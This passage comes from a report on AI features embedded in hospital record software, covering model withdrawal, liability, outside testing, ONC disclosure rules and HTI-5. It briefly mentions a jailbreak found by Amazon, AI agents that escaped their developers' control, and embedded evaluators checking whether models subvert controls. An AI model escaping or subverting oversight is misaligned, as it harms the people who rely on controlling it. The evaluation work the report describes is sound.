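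AWS said that evening that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across its Copilot products the same day but kept older Claude models available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, and access through the cloud services was to follow.

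A developer can therefore withdraw a model from other companies' platforms within hours, at least when the platform offers it by name. It's less clear what happens to products further down the supply chain. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies to check whether secondary platforms were still routing traffic to the withdrawn models. A business that bought a writing tool from a small vendor might not have known that the tool used Fable 5. Epic doesn't name the models behind its features, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the order affected any hospital.

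Applying the order also required knowing users' nationality. Anthropic could switch the model off but didn't know who was using it. Employers often know their staff's nationality from right-to-work checks, but they had no part in the decision. If platforms had been able to confirm reliably whether each user was allowed access, without sharing other personal details, Anthropic might have kept some customers connected, but building such a system in an evening wasn't realistic.

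Amazon's role can be interpreted in two ways. It sells access to Claude and had the staff and motive to test the model. Its testing provided an extra check and found a weakness that remained after Anthropic's release testing. But Amazon also sells models that compete with Claude. The jailbreak was real, and Anthropic added safeguards before the model returned, but that doesn't settle whether withdrawing the model from everyone was proportionate.

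### Memorial Health's 50 features

A customer can also act before anything goes wrong. Diaz reported that Memorial Health held back 50 of Epic's AI features. It needed no government order or cooperation from a model developer to do so.

Other hospitals have to make such choices while they install the record system. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems begin activating Epic’s new features* reports that Penn State Health, which has six hospitals, signed up for Epic's full set of AI tools and was deciding which to use from the first day and which to leave until later. Starting everything together would save a second round of training but make problems harder to trace, because it would be hard to separate the effect of an AI tool from that of the new record system. Danish auditors had trouble separating such effects in a simpler case.

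Memorial's decision is not evidence that the 50 features were unsafe. A hospital might wait because its trainers are busy. Waiting also delays any benefit a feature would have brought. For example, Memorial Hermann (2026), an unrelated health system in Houston, uses Epic's Art to draft plain-language explanations of test results, which clinicians review and edit. Patients at hospitals without this feature may have to wait longer for an explanation or try to interpret the results themselves.

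Being able to turn a feature on or off also gives a hospital only coarse control. At UW Health, staff could write the instructions for drafted replies but couldn't change the model's settings. A clinical committee approves a feature as it works at the time. If the vendor later changes the underlying model, as happened several times at Emory, the committee's evidence goes out of date even though the feature keeps its name and place on the screen. A right to refuse model changes, as well as features, would be useful to a cautious hospital.

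### Who answers in law

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The act treats a company that builds another company's model into its own product as the provider of that product. For the drafted replies in Groningen, OpenAI would be the provider of the model, Epic the provider of the system and the hospital the deployer. Saint-Luc in Brussels built its own assistant on a downloadable model, so it would be both provider and deployer of that system.

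Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The reporting duty is of limited use if the provider never hears about an incident, such as one in a hospital.

The act's heavier requirements are for high-risk systems, which include software for emergency triage and many AI medical devices. A hospital that deploys such a system must assign trained people to oversee it, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell the provider about serious incidents. These requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone those dates to December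 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

This would create the missing link from the hospital back to the vendor, but perhaps not for the tools that hospitals use most, because tools that draft messages and visit notes may not count as high-risk. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A local instruction like Emory's, which told the model to leave out precautionary advice, could lead to a dispute over what counts as a substantial modification.

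In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device according to its intended use. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions: it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, works from medical information, supports a health professional's decision, and lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA's guidance of January 2026 is more permissive than the 2022 version it replaced. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the other conditions.

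The exemption is for tools that advise professionals, so the same answer from the same model could fall under different rules when Emmie gives it to a patient than when it is shown to a doctor. The company that offers a medical function is generally responsible to the FDA for it, so the agency would usually deal with Epic or an independent vendor before dealing with the developer of a model that has no specific medical purpose.

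The fourth condition relies heavily on the clinician. It requires that a doctor be able to check a recommendation, but a busy doctor may not do so. The physicians tested by Biro and colleagues were also able to check their drafts, and they still missed most of the errors.

### One fault at every customer

Platforms have advantages for oversight. Epic's users sign in with hospital-issued accounts, so the hospital can find out who opened a chart and which feature they used. If a faulty model drafted replies for three days, the hospital could in principle list the affected patients and contact them. The hospital would have no such list if a nurse pasted patients' questions into a personal ChatGPT account.

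The extra layers also make it easier for each party to blame another. Suppose the model drafts a reply to a patient that repeats a dose from an outdated note. The developer can say the model received the wrong information, Epic can say the hospital wrote the instructions, and the hospital can say a physician approved the message. Each has a point, and the patient's lawyer may need records from all three to work out what happened.

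Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many organisations relying on the same algorithm. In a 2021 article, Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled employers ranking job applicants and showed that a shared algorithm can be more accurate than each employer's own judgement and still lead to worse hiring overall, because the employers' choices are no longer independent. Bommasani and colleagues later examined a related harm, in which the same people get a bad result from every system they meet. In medicine, a patient could seek a second opinion at another hospital and get the same error.

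A hypothetical example shows when sharing a tool is worse. Suppose 500 hospitals use the same drafting tool, and a fault produces one harmful reply a day at each. Staff at any one hospital have a 1% chance of noticing the fault on a given day, so there is about a 99% chance that somebody notices on the first day. If that person reports it to the vendor, which corrects it within the week, patients receive about 3,500 harmful replies. If reports don't reach the vendor and each hospital has to discover the fault alone, discovery takes about 100 days on average, and patients receive about 50,000 harmful replies.

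Now suppose the 500 hospitals each use a different tool, and one in ten tools has this kind of fault. The 50 affected hospitals each take about 100 days to notice, which gives 5,000 harmful replies. The shared tool produces slightly fewer harmful replies than the separate tools if reporting works, and ten times as many if it doesn't. The result depends on the invented numbers, but it suggests that a hospital on a widely used platform should care a good deal about how the vendor collects reports from other hospitals and how fast it acts.

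Buying from different vendors may not provide much independence, because two rival products can run on the same model. GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026) records that a problem at the model's provider disrupted Fable 5 across GitHub's Copilot products on 30 July 2026. Any other product that depended on the same service could have had trouble that morning. Programmers using Copilot could pick another model from a menu. In the published accounts of Epic's drafted replies, clinicians have no such menu and must write the reply themselves if the model fails.

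## Who is allowed to test an embedded model

The companies that monitor an embedded model also largely decide who else can test it. Outside testers can find faults that a vendor missed, as University of Michigan researchers did with Epic's first sepsis model.

### Four testers and what they need

A hospital can test an AI feature on its own patients and staff. An independent researcher, for example at a university, chooses the research question and has no obligations to the vendor. A contracted assessor works under an agreement with a company and usually promises to keep some information confidential. A government agency may have the legal power to examine a product, or may rely on the company's consent.

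A thorough test requires an account, the model's version, the hidden instructions in each prompt, logs, realistic data and freedom to publish. The table shows what is usual for AI features in hospital record software. Some entries are inferences because most contracts are private.

| Tester | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | An account, its own logs, instructions and patient records | The vendor's instructions and a say over model changes |
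| Independent researcher | Freedom to choose the question | An account, logs and real records, unless a hospital shares them |
| Contracted assessor | Whatever the contract provides, sometimes including internal records | Full control over what it publishes |
| Government agency | Legal authority over some products | Staff to test each hospital's set-up |

Some tests need only part of the list. A tester needs only an account and realistic charts to find out how often drafted replies contain a wrong dose. Explaining those errors also requires the instructions and data that the software sent to the model. Anyone repeating the test a year later has to know which model version it covered.

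University hospitals can fill two of these roles at once. The Michigan researchers worked for one of Epic's customers, so they had the sepsis model's scores and the patients' records, and as academics they were used to publishing. Most published tests of Epic's AI come from hospitals like theirs, so a fault that appears only with a small rural hospital's records is less likely to be published.

### What a test of the bare model leaves out

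Developers and their assessors mostly test a model on its own or inside the developer's own products. A platform adds instructions, retrieval (in which software selects facts from the record for the prompt) and sometimes filters that block certain answers. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said of agents in October 2026 that testing only the model may miss the effect of the surrounding software, and that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

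As an invented example, suppose a developer tests its model on 1,000 questions about doses, each with the patient's full medication list, and the model gets 20 wrong. A platform then builds a feature that sends the model only the latest clinical note. In 150 of the 1,000 cases the note lacks the current dose, and the model guesses wrongly in half of them. Those 75 errors, plus 17 from the other 850 cases at the original 2% error rate, make 92. A model with half that error rate would still make about 84 errors if it guessed wrongly just as often when the dose was missing.

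The extra software can also make a product safer than its model. If the platform blocks every draft that mentions a dose, a test of the bare model overstates the product's danger. Such tests are still worth doing because they are cheap and can rule a model out early. A model that confuses drug names in a plain chat window will probably confuse them in a patient's record too.

The platform may also change the model after the test. A hospital can look for unannounced changes by sending the same 200 invented messages through the feature every month and asking a clinician to grade the drafts. If a new model raised the rate of serious errors from 5% to 10%, the clinician would find about 20 instead of 10, an increase that chance would rarely produce. If the rate rose from 1% to 2%, the count would rise from about two to four, which the hospital couldn't distinguish from chance. To catch an increase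 in rare errors, it would need a much larger test or a vendor that announces its changes.

### Contracts that limit testing and publication

Makers of health record software used to restrict what customers could say about it. In 2015 Politico obtained 11 contracts between these vendors and US health systems, and 10 had a clause that could keep a lot of information about the software from the public.

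The standard terms of the large cloud services have been more open. AWS and Google Cloud have for years let customers publish benchmarks if they disclose what others need to repeat the test and let the cloud company test their products in return. The first condition is sensible but hard to meet for an embedded model, because a hospital can't publish its patients' charts and a software vendor may not want to publish its instructions to the model. These terms also apply to whoever rents the model, while a hospital that uses it through Epic has a contract with Epic, whose terms for AI features are not public.

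Contracted assessors have accepted tighter limits. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes from its agreements for pre-release tests. Under one excerpt, assessors needed written approval before publishing anything and had to treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Another lifted confidentiality from noncommercial research on versions already released to the public. OpenAI said that it reviewed reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and that it never made payment depend on the results.

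That exception would not be enough for an embedded model. A researcher could publish how a released GPT model answers in OpenAI's own service, but Epic controls the instructions given to the embedded model and the hospital controls its own records. All three organisations might have to agree before anyone could publish a full account of how the model produced a single draft reply.

### The US rule on speaking about record software

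US law now bars many of the clauses that Politico found. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the federal programme that certifies record software. To stay certified, developers have to meet its conditions, including one on communications that implements the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016.

Under eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, a developer may not restrict communication about the usability, interoperability or security of its software, users' experiences with it, how they have used it, or the developer's business practices in exchanging health data. Since 30 June 2020, developers have been barred from signing or enforcing contracts that break the rule. ONC's *Certification Companion Guide* (2020) explains that retaliation and intimidation also count as violations, and that a developer could lose its certification.

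Some reports get complete protection, even if they contain trade secrets. The developer can't restrict what a hospital tells a government agency, an accreditation organisation or a patient safety organisation about an injury or hazard. The same applies to reports to government about cyberattacks and information blocking.

For other communications, the rule allows developers to set five kinds of limit:

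- They may restrict what their own employees and contractors say.
- They may restrict disclosure of parts of the software that users don't see.
- They may protect intellectual property, but no more broadly than necessary, and they can't prevent fair use of copyrighted material.
- They may require people to share only as many screenshots, and as much video, as the point needs, and not to alter them except by resizing or annotating.
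- They may keep what a customer learns in testing before release confidential, but once the product is on sale customers can discuss it like any other.

The rule does not mention AI, but its wording covers much of what a tester would want to publish. ONC counts clinical decision support, alerts, templates and error handling as part of usability. The rule also protects communications about customisations and about ways in which software "did not function as was represented". A doctor could therefore publish the share of Epic's drafts that contained a wrong dose, and a patient could describe a bad answer from an assistant in the hospital's portal. ONC's *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022) names researchers among the users who can speak openly.

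A vendor could probably forbid a hospital to publish the hidden instructions the vendor adds to a prompt, because ONC's examples of what users don't see include software documentation and algorithms that run in the background. The model's version may fall under the same exception if the software doesn't display it. A hospital could still quote both the instructions and the version in a report to a patient safety organisation about a dangerous draft. The public can therefore learn how often a feature fails more easily than why it fails.

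Coverage also depends on certification. The rule applies to a developer's conduct with respect to its certified software, so a vendor that sells an AI tool as a separate, uncertified product could argue that the rule doesn't apply. A company that sells only a scribe may have no certified software, and the rule doesn't cover OpenAI's ChatGPT or Microsoft's office software. A hospital may therefore have a clearer right to publicly criticise Epic's drafted replies than to criticise a start-up's scribe.

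The rule stops Epic from silencing a hospital that has tested a feature, but it doesn't give anyone access to do the testing. Epic doesn't have to help with a test or give outside researchers access. The rule doesn't bind the hospital either, and the hospital may prefer not to embarrass a supplier it expects to keep for decades.

This is the text as it stood in August 2026. In October ONC issued a deregulatory rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5. The rule also covers the conditions developers must meet, so researchers should check the current wording before relying on this text. HTI-5 drops a requirement to give users 31 facts about predictive tools, including how the developer validated them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). If vendors disclose less, the freedom to publish local tests matters more.

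### What Anthropic and OpenAI let assessors see

Model developers have recently given outside evaluators more access than record vendors have. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, desks in its offices and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

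Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic decides what falls into these categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, without revealing the redacted information.

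METR soon had to use that right. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of important evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check the reasoning themselves.

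OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to that.

Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of OpenAI models, including at least one used only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They may also review selected safety tests and many transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides what to grant, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the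 full report.

The other assessors have different tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire studies models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, a role that Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares to contract work.

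Critics think these terms are too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. She said conversations with staff matter because they reveal what an assessor didn't know to ask about. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

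### Whether that access reaches other companies' products

Neither programme gives assessors access to Epic's drafted replies. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". Anthropic's arrangement is broader, since METR can examine how the company manages risk, which could include how it deals with cloud partners. But Anthropic can give METR access only to its own files, which don't include Epic's instructions or a hospital's logs. Anthropic could also require METR to leave out any evidence it found in customers' data.

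The developers have a good reason to start with their own operations. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, because the problems arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo means the developer's controls, but the argument applies equally to a hospital, where the platform and the hospital set many of the controls.

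Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a consultancy that may come closer to testing products in use. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Accenture will draw on its knowledge of how businesses use AI. But Accenture's task is to evaluate Anthropic's models and safeguards, not the products that Anthropic's customers build. Accenture also earns money by helping organisations adopt AI, so it has less distance from the industry than a nonprofit.

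No incumbent platform appears to have invited assessors in on similar terms. Google and Meta come closest, because both own widely used platforms and gave METR access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That exercise covered agents the companies used internally, not the AI in Google's office software or in WhatsApp. Microsoft pays researchers who report security flaws in Copilot, so outsiders can raise problems like the email attack described earlier. Such a programme would normally not cover a draft that gives a patient bad advice, because that isn't a security flaw.

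Governments don't fill this gap in testing embedded models either. OpenAI works with American and British government institutes that test frontier models, but those institutes also concentrate on the models themselves. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them, while national authorities supervise the products built on them. US certification of health record software mainly checks whether it can perform set functions, such as exchanging data. ONC's proposed HTI-5 rule (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*) would also have cut back developers' duty to test certified software in real use.

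### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Platforms have legitimate reasons to limit outside tests. A realistic test of drafted replies needs charts with diagnoses, medications and family details, and patients who wrote to their doctors did not agree to take part in an experiment. Privacy is a strong reason to keep outsiders away from real charts, but it hardly justifies refusing a test with invented patients, which hospitals already use when they set up ChatGPT's connection to Epic. Hospital staff can also run an outsider's test on real records and release only the totals.

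Security is a better argument against publishing instructions than against testing them. An attacker who knows the exact wording can more easily write a message that overrides it. But attackers can also find weaknesses by trial and error, and a vendor that never hears from friendly testers may learn of a flaw only after somebody exploits it. Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and publish the details once the company has had time to fix it.

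The argument from trade secrets is stronger for AI features than it might seem. In the Mayo Clinic comparison, the software around the model seemed to matter more than the choice between two leading models, so a vendor's instructions and retrieval may well be the valuable part of its product. The same result also makes them the part that most needs testing. Publishing an error rate reveals little about how a feature works, and the Michigan team exposed the sepsis model's weakness without publishing its formula. So a vendor can reasonably keep its instructions from competitors while letting an assessor read them in confidence and letting anyone publish how often the drafts are wrong.

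Vendors also worry about unfair tests. Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had used an unsuitable threshold, and a test of last year's model can damage the reputation of this year's model. Giving vendors a fixed period to reply before publication would address most of these concerns. Requiring the vendor's approval goes much further, because it lets the vendor suppress an accurate result.

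### Ways to widen access

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed legal protection for researchers. Developers' terms of use often forbid getting around a model's safeguards, so a researcher who tests them may lose an account or face a lawsuit. Under the proposal, companies would promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. The US Justice Department already tells prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and research on bias or bad medical advice may not count as security research.

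A safe harbour would help people who test ChatGPT or Copilot, since they can get accounts. It would do less for a researcher who wants to test Epic, because the first obstacle there is getting an account.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and a larger group, recommends standard flaw reports, programmes at each developer to receive them, and a way to pass each report to every company it may affect. The last recommendation suits embedded models well. If a hospital finds that a model confuses two drug names, a competing vendor's scribe may have the same fault, but the hospital has no reason to know which other products use the model. A coordinator who did know could warn the companies that make them.

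Disclosure would help testers decide where to look. The AI Agent Index, first published by university researchers in 2025, records what developers disclose about their agents. Fewer than one in ten of its first 67 entries included a reported outside safety evaluation. The lack of a reported evaluation doesn't mean that a product is unsafe, or even untested, but it gives a hospital's buyers a reason to ask about testing before they sign a contract.

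In 2024 Epic released seismometer, free software that hospitals can use to compare a predictive model's scores with what later happened to their patients, both overall and by patient group. Anyone can inspect the code, which matters because Epic also sells models that hospitals will test with it. The method suits a sepsis score but not an AI-drafted reply, which a person has to read to evaluate.

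Hospitals could share much of that work. Suppose 100 hospitals each spend 200 hours designing and running a test of drafted replies, or 20,000 hours in total. If one group instead spent 1,000 hours writing invented patients, messages and a marking guide, and each hospital spent 30 hours running the test, the total would be 4,000 hours. Each hospital would still have to run the test itself because local instructions differ. The group should keep some cases secret, or vendors could adjust their features to pass them.

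The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, encourages this kind of work. In September 2025 it issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and companies, that recommends local checks, continued monitoring and confidential reporting of safety events involving AI. The guidance is voluntary, and a small hospital may not have the staff to follow it. Reporting should be the easiest part to adopt, because the communications rule fully protects hazard reports sent to accreditation and patient safety organisations. These organisations could compare reports from many hospitals and notice a fault that each hospital had seen only once.

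A platform vendor could also admit an outside team, as the developers have. Epic might give the team a test environment, Epic's own instructions to the model and a history of model changes. The team could publish error rates but would keep the instructions confidential. One team could then examine features that hundreds of hospitals use, though it would miss the effect of each hospital's own instructions. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If governments want such evaluators to help patients as well, that support will have to cover evaluators at companies that build on other developers' models.

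## Rules that open health records and disclose AI tools

Two sets of US rules affect AI inside health record software. One makes record vendors share patients' data with other companies' products. The other has made vendors describe the predictive tools they supply, but it ends on 28 December 2026. The evidence on what these rules changed comes from surveys, complaints and individual cases, because regulators didn't set up either as an experiment.

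### The ban on information blocking

By the mid-2010s, public money had paid for many hospitals' electronic record systems, but those systems often couldn't exchange data. Congress responded by banning information blocking in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Information blocking is a practice likely to interfere with access to, exchange of or use of electronic health information, unless another law requires the practice or an exception covers it. ONC wrote the detailed rules, which took effect in April 2021.

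The ban applies to health care providers, developers of certified record software and the exchanges that pass records between organisations. Epic and the hospitals that use its software have to comply. OpenAI doesn't have to unless it certifies software of its own or runs an exchange, so it can benefit from the ban without having to share the data ChatGPT holds. The legal standard is also stricter for vendors than for hospitals. A vendor breaks the law if it should have known that a practice was likely to interfere with access, while a hospital breaks it only if it knew the practice was unreasonable.

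ONC describes the exceptions in the Federal Register (2024) as "reasonable and necessary activities". A vendor can refuse or delay a request to prevent harm to a patient, to protect privacy or security, or to maintain its system. It can also refuse an infeasible request, or offer the data in another way if the two sides can't agree on terms. It can charge for licences and access and make a reasonable profit, but it can't charge a company more for being a competitor.

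These exceptions are sensible, but they make violations hard to prove. Suppose Epic takes four months to review the security of an outside scribe. The security exception covers that delay only if the review addresses a specific risk and treats similar companies alike. To check for equal treatment, an investigator would need to know how long Epic takes to review products that don't compete with its own, and Epic holds most of that information.

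### A request for a patient's medications

A right to data is of little use if every vendor delivers the data in a different form, so ONC requires certified software to offer an API based on Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard that divides a record into pieces such as allergies, test results and prescriptions. Developers had to supply the API to their customers by the end of 2022. Certification is voluntary, but Medicare's rules give hospitals a strong reason to use certified software, and more than 96% of them do, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

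Suppose a doctor wants an outside app to list the current prescriptions of a patient whose identifier is 12345. The doctor signs in through the hospital, which gives the app a temporary token stating what it may read. The app then sends the hospital's server this request:

`GET MedicationRequest?patient=12345&intent=order&status=active`

"GET" marks a request to read data. The rest limits the request to this patient's prescriptions that are orders and still active. The server checks the token and returns a list. One entry might be furosemide, 20 mg, once a day, with the date and the prescriber's name. Each entry normally includes a code from a national list of drugs, so the app can match two brand names for the same medicine.

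The app's maker could send almost the same request to a hospital that uses Oracle Health, which saves a good deal of engineering work. It saves less work for other kinds of data. McDermott+'s *ONC Final Rule Adopts New Health IT Certification Requirements* notes that many items in a later version of the required data set have no standard vocabulary, so two hospitals may describe the same thing differently.

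The list also shows what doctors ordered, which may differ from what the patient takes. If a doctor halved the dose by telephone and recorded the change only in a note, the app would have to read the note as well. The app also can't correct the prescription, because certification requires support only for reading records, even though FHIR includes commands for creating and changing them.

### How often companies still block data

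The inspector general of the US health department has been able to fine software developers and exchanges up to $1 million per violation since September 2023. Hospitals that block information can lose part of their annual increase in Medicare payments, under a rule that took effect in mid-2024. When the department announced a crackdown in September 2025, the inspector general had not announced any fines. ONC had received more than 1,000 complaints by then, most about health care providers.

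The threat of fines may have changed companies' behaviour, so the lack of fines doesn't show that the ban failed. But a small vendor that depends on Epic's cooperation may also hesitate to complain, especially if it expects to wait years for a result.

Surveys give a better idea of the trend. Everson, Patel and Adler-Milstein surveyed health information exchanges in 2019, before the ban took effect, and 55% said that record vendors blocked information at least sometimes. The share was lower among hospitals in 2021. In a national survey by Everson, Healy and Patel, 17% of hospitals thought that software developers sometimes or often blocked information, while 36% thought that other providers did.

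By July 2026 fewer exchanges were reporting information blocking, but ONC warned that some companies could be doing it frequently (Olsen, 2026, *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking*). Both can be true, and frequent blocking by a few companies could matter more than the drop in reports. If the number of vendors that block data fell from eight to two, but one of the two supplied 40% of hospitals, most of the problem might remain.

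The improvement is still some evidence that the ban helped, but FHIR and national networks for exchanging records also spread in the same years, among other changes. The surveys also record what respondents believed, which an investigator might not confirm. Their main weakness for AI is that they ask exchanges, which see whether records move between hospitals but have little reason to know whether a scribe company waited six months for access to a chart. A survey of independent AI vendors would be more useful.

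### Model cards under HTI-1

Hospitals often knew little about the predictive tools in their record software. ONC's January 2024 rule, HTI-1, addressed this by requiring developers to provide a model card, a structured disclosure of what an AI tool is for, how its developer built and tested it, and its known limits.

The rule's broad definition of predictive tools, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024), covered technology that learns relationships from training data and supports decisions by producing a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A sepsis score clearly qualified. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI* expected large language models to qualify too, if a certified developer supplied them and people used them to support decisions. A drafted reply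 about changing a dose might count, but one about parking would not.

Each card had 31 entries. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), they included the tool's developer and funding source, its intended use, unsuitable uses, its training data and any demographic data it relied on. Other entries covered validation, performance and monitoring plans. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language description from within the software, and developers had to manage the tool's risks.

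Such a card for Epic's first sepsis model would have given hospitals a reason to ask how Epic defined sepsis, and would have shown whether anyone outside the company had validated the model. But only a test on other patients could have revealed the weakness that the Michigan team found. The card would not have, because a developer could leave the entries on outside validation empty if it said it had no information.

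### Tools that needed no card

The requirement applied to tools that developers supplied as part of their certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. It did not cover tools that a hospital built itself or bought elsewhere. Crowell & Moring note that it excluded these tools even if they used data from the record software and sent results back to the clinician's screen.

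ONC first proposed a wider rule that would have covered tools that merely connected to certified software. Developers objected that they couldn't describe how another company had trained its model, and ONC narrowed the rule. Their objection was reasonable, but the change left a large gap, because many hospitals also use third-party models or build their own. A hospital could have two sepsis alerts on the same screen and a card for only one of them.

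The cards also suited older predictive models better than tools that draft replies. None of the 31 entries specifically required developers to state which company's general-purpose model a tool ran on, so Epic could have completed a card for its drafting feature without mentioning the change to GPT-5.1. The card described the tool as Epic supplied it, so it would not have included Emory's own instruction to leave out precautionary advice.

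### The final HTI-5 rule

In December 2025 ONC proposed HTI-5, which would have made the certification programme much smaller. The final rule, which ONC released on 26 October 2026, is more modest than the sweeping overhaul it first planned (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification*). The table compares the two, using ONC's figures for the proposal and figures from *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) for the final rule.

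| | Proposal, December 2025 | Final rule, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria removed | 34 of 60 | 14 of 60 |
| Criteria revised | 7 | 7 |
| Criteria left unchanged | 19 | 39 |
| Model cards | End | End |
| Changes to information-blocking rules | Several | Deferred |
| Estimated savings | $1.53 billion | $1.55 billion |

ONC kept the basic requirements on privacy, security and usability. But the requirements to provide model cards and manage the risks of predictive tools end when most of the rule takes effect. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives that date as 28 December. Developers may still publish model cards voluntarily, but a hospital that uses them would be wise to save copies before then.

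The savings estimate hardly changed, although ONC removed 20 fewer criteria than it had proposed. The 20 criteria it kept may have cost developers little, or ONC may have calculated the two figures differently. For the final figure, ONC assumed savings of $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7% a year. The savings come mainly from lower compliance and testing costs for developers.

Some of the work will move to hospitals. If 2,000 of them each spent 50 hours a year obtaining the same information, at $100 an hour, the cost would be $10 million. That is well below the $108.1 million developers would save, though only part of that saving comes from dropping model cards. The cost would be larger if hospitals didn't do the work and missed a faulty tool as a result, but nobody has a good estimate of it.

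### The argument over who read the cards

When ONC proposed ending model cards, it said they had no demonstrated clinical utility and cited White House policy on deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. In the final rule, according to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC added that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

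A large majority of those who commented on the cards opposed removing them. Some replied that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose AI tools, negotiate contracts and investigate safety problems, rather than clinicians at the bedside. Those staff might read a card twice, once before buying a tool and once after something went wrong, and counting how often doctors open it would miss both readings.

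The critics are right that ONC's evidence was about the wrong readers, but they had little evidence of their own. They would have needed to show that cards led hospitals to reject tools, change thresholds or test more. The national figures on local testing described earlier end in 2024, just before developers had to provide the cards.

Because of the gap in the rule, predictive tools from record vendors had cards from January 2025 and most outside tools did not. Researchers could have checked whether hospitals' scrutiny of the vendors' tools improved more than their scrutiny of the others. They would have needed to ask about the two groups separately, before and after the change. ONC, which funds the main hospital survey, was well placed to ask, but the requirement will end after less than two years without such a study.

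ONC's other argument, that different regulators cover the same ground, is only partly convincing. Much of the decision support in record software falls outside the FDA's device rules. The rule against discrimination applies to the hospital, which must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that could disadvantage protected groups. A card listing a tool's use of race or age was an obvious place to start. Hospitals will keep that duty but will have to ask vendors for the information themselves. A large health system can insist on it in a contract, but an independent hospital has less bargaining power.

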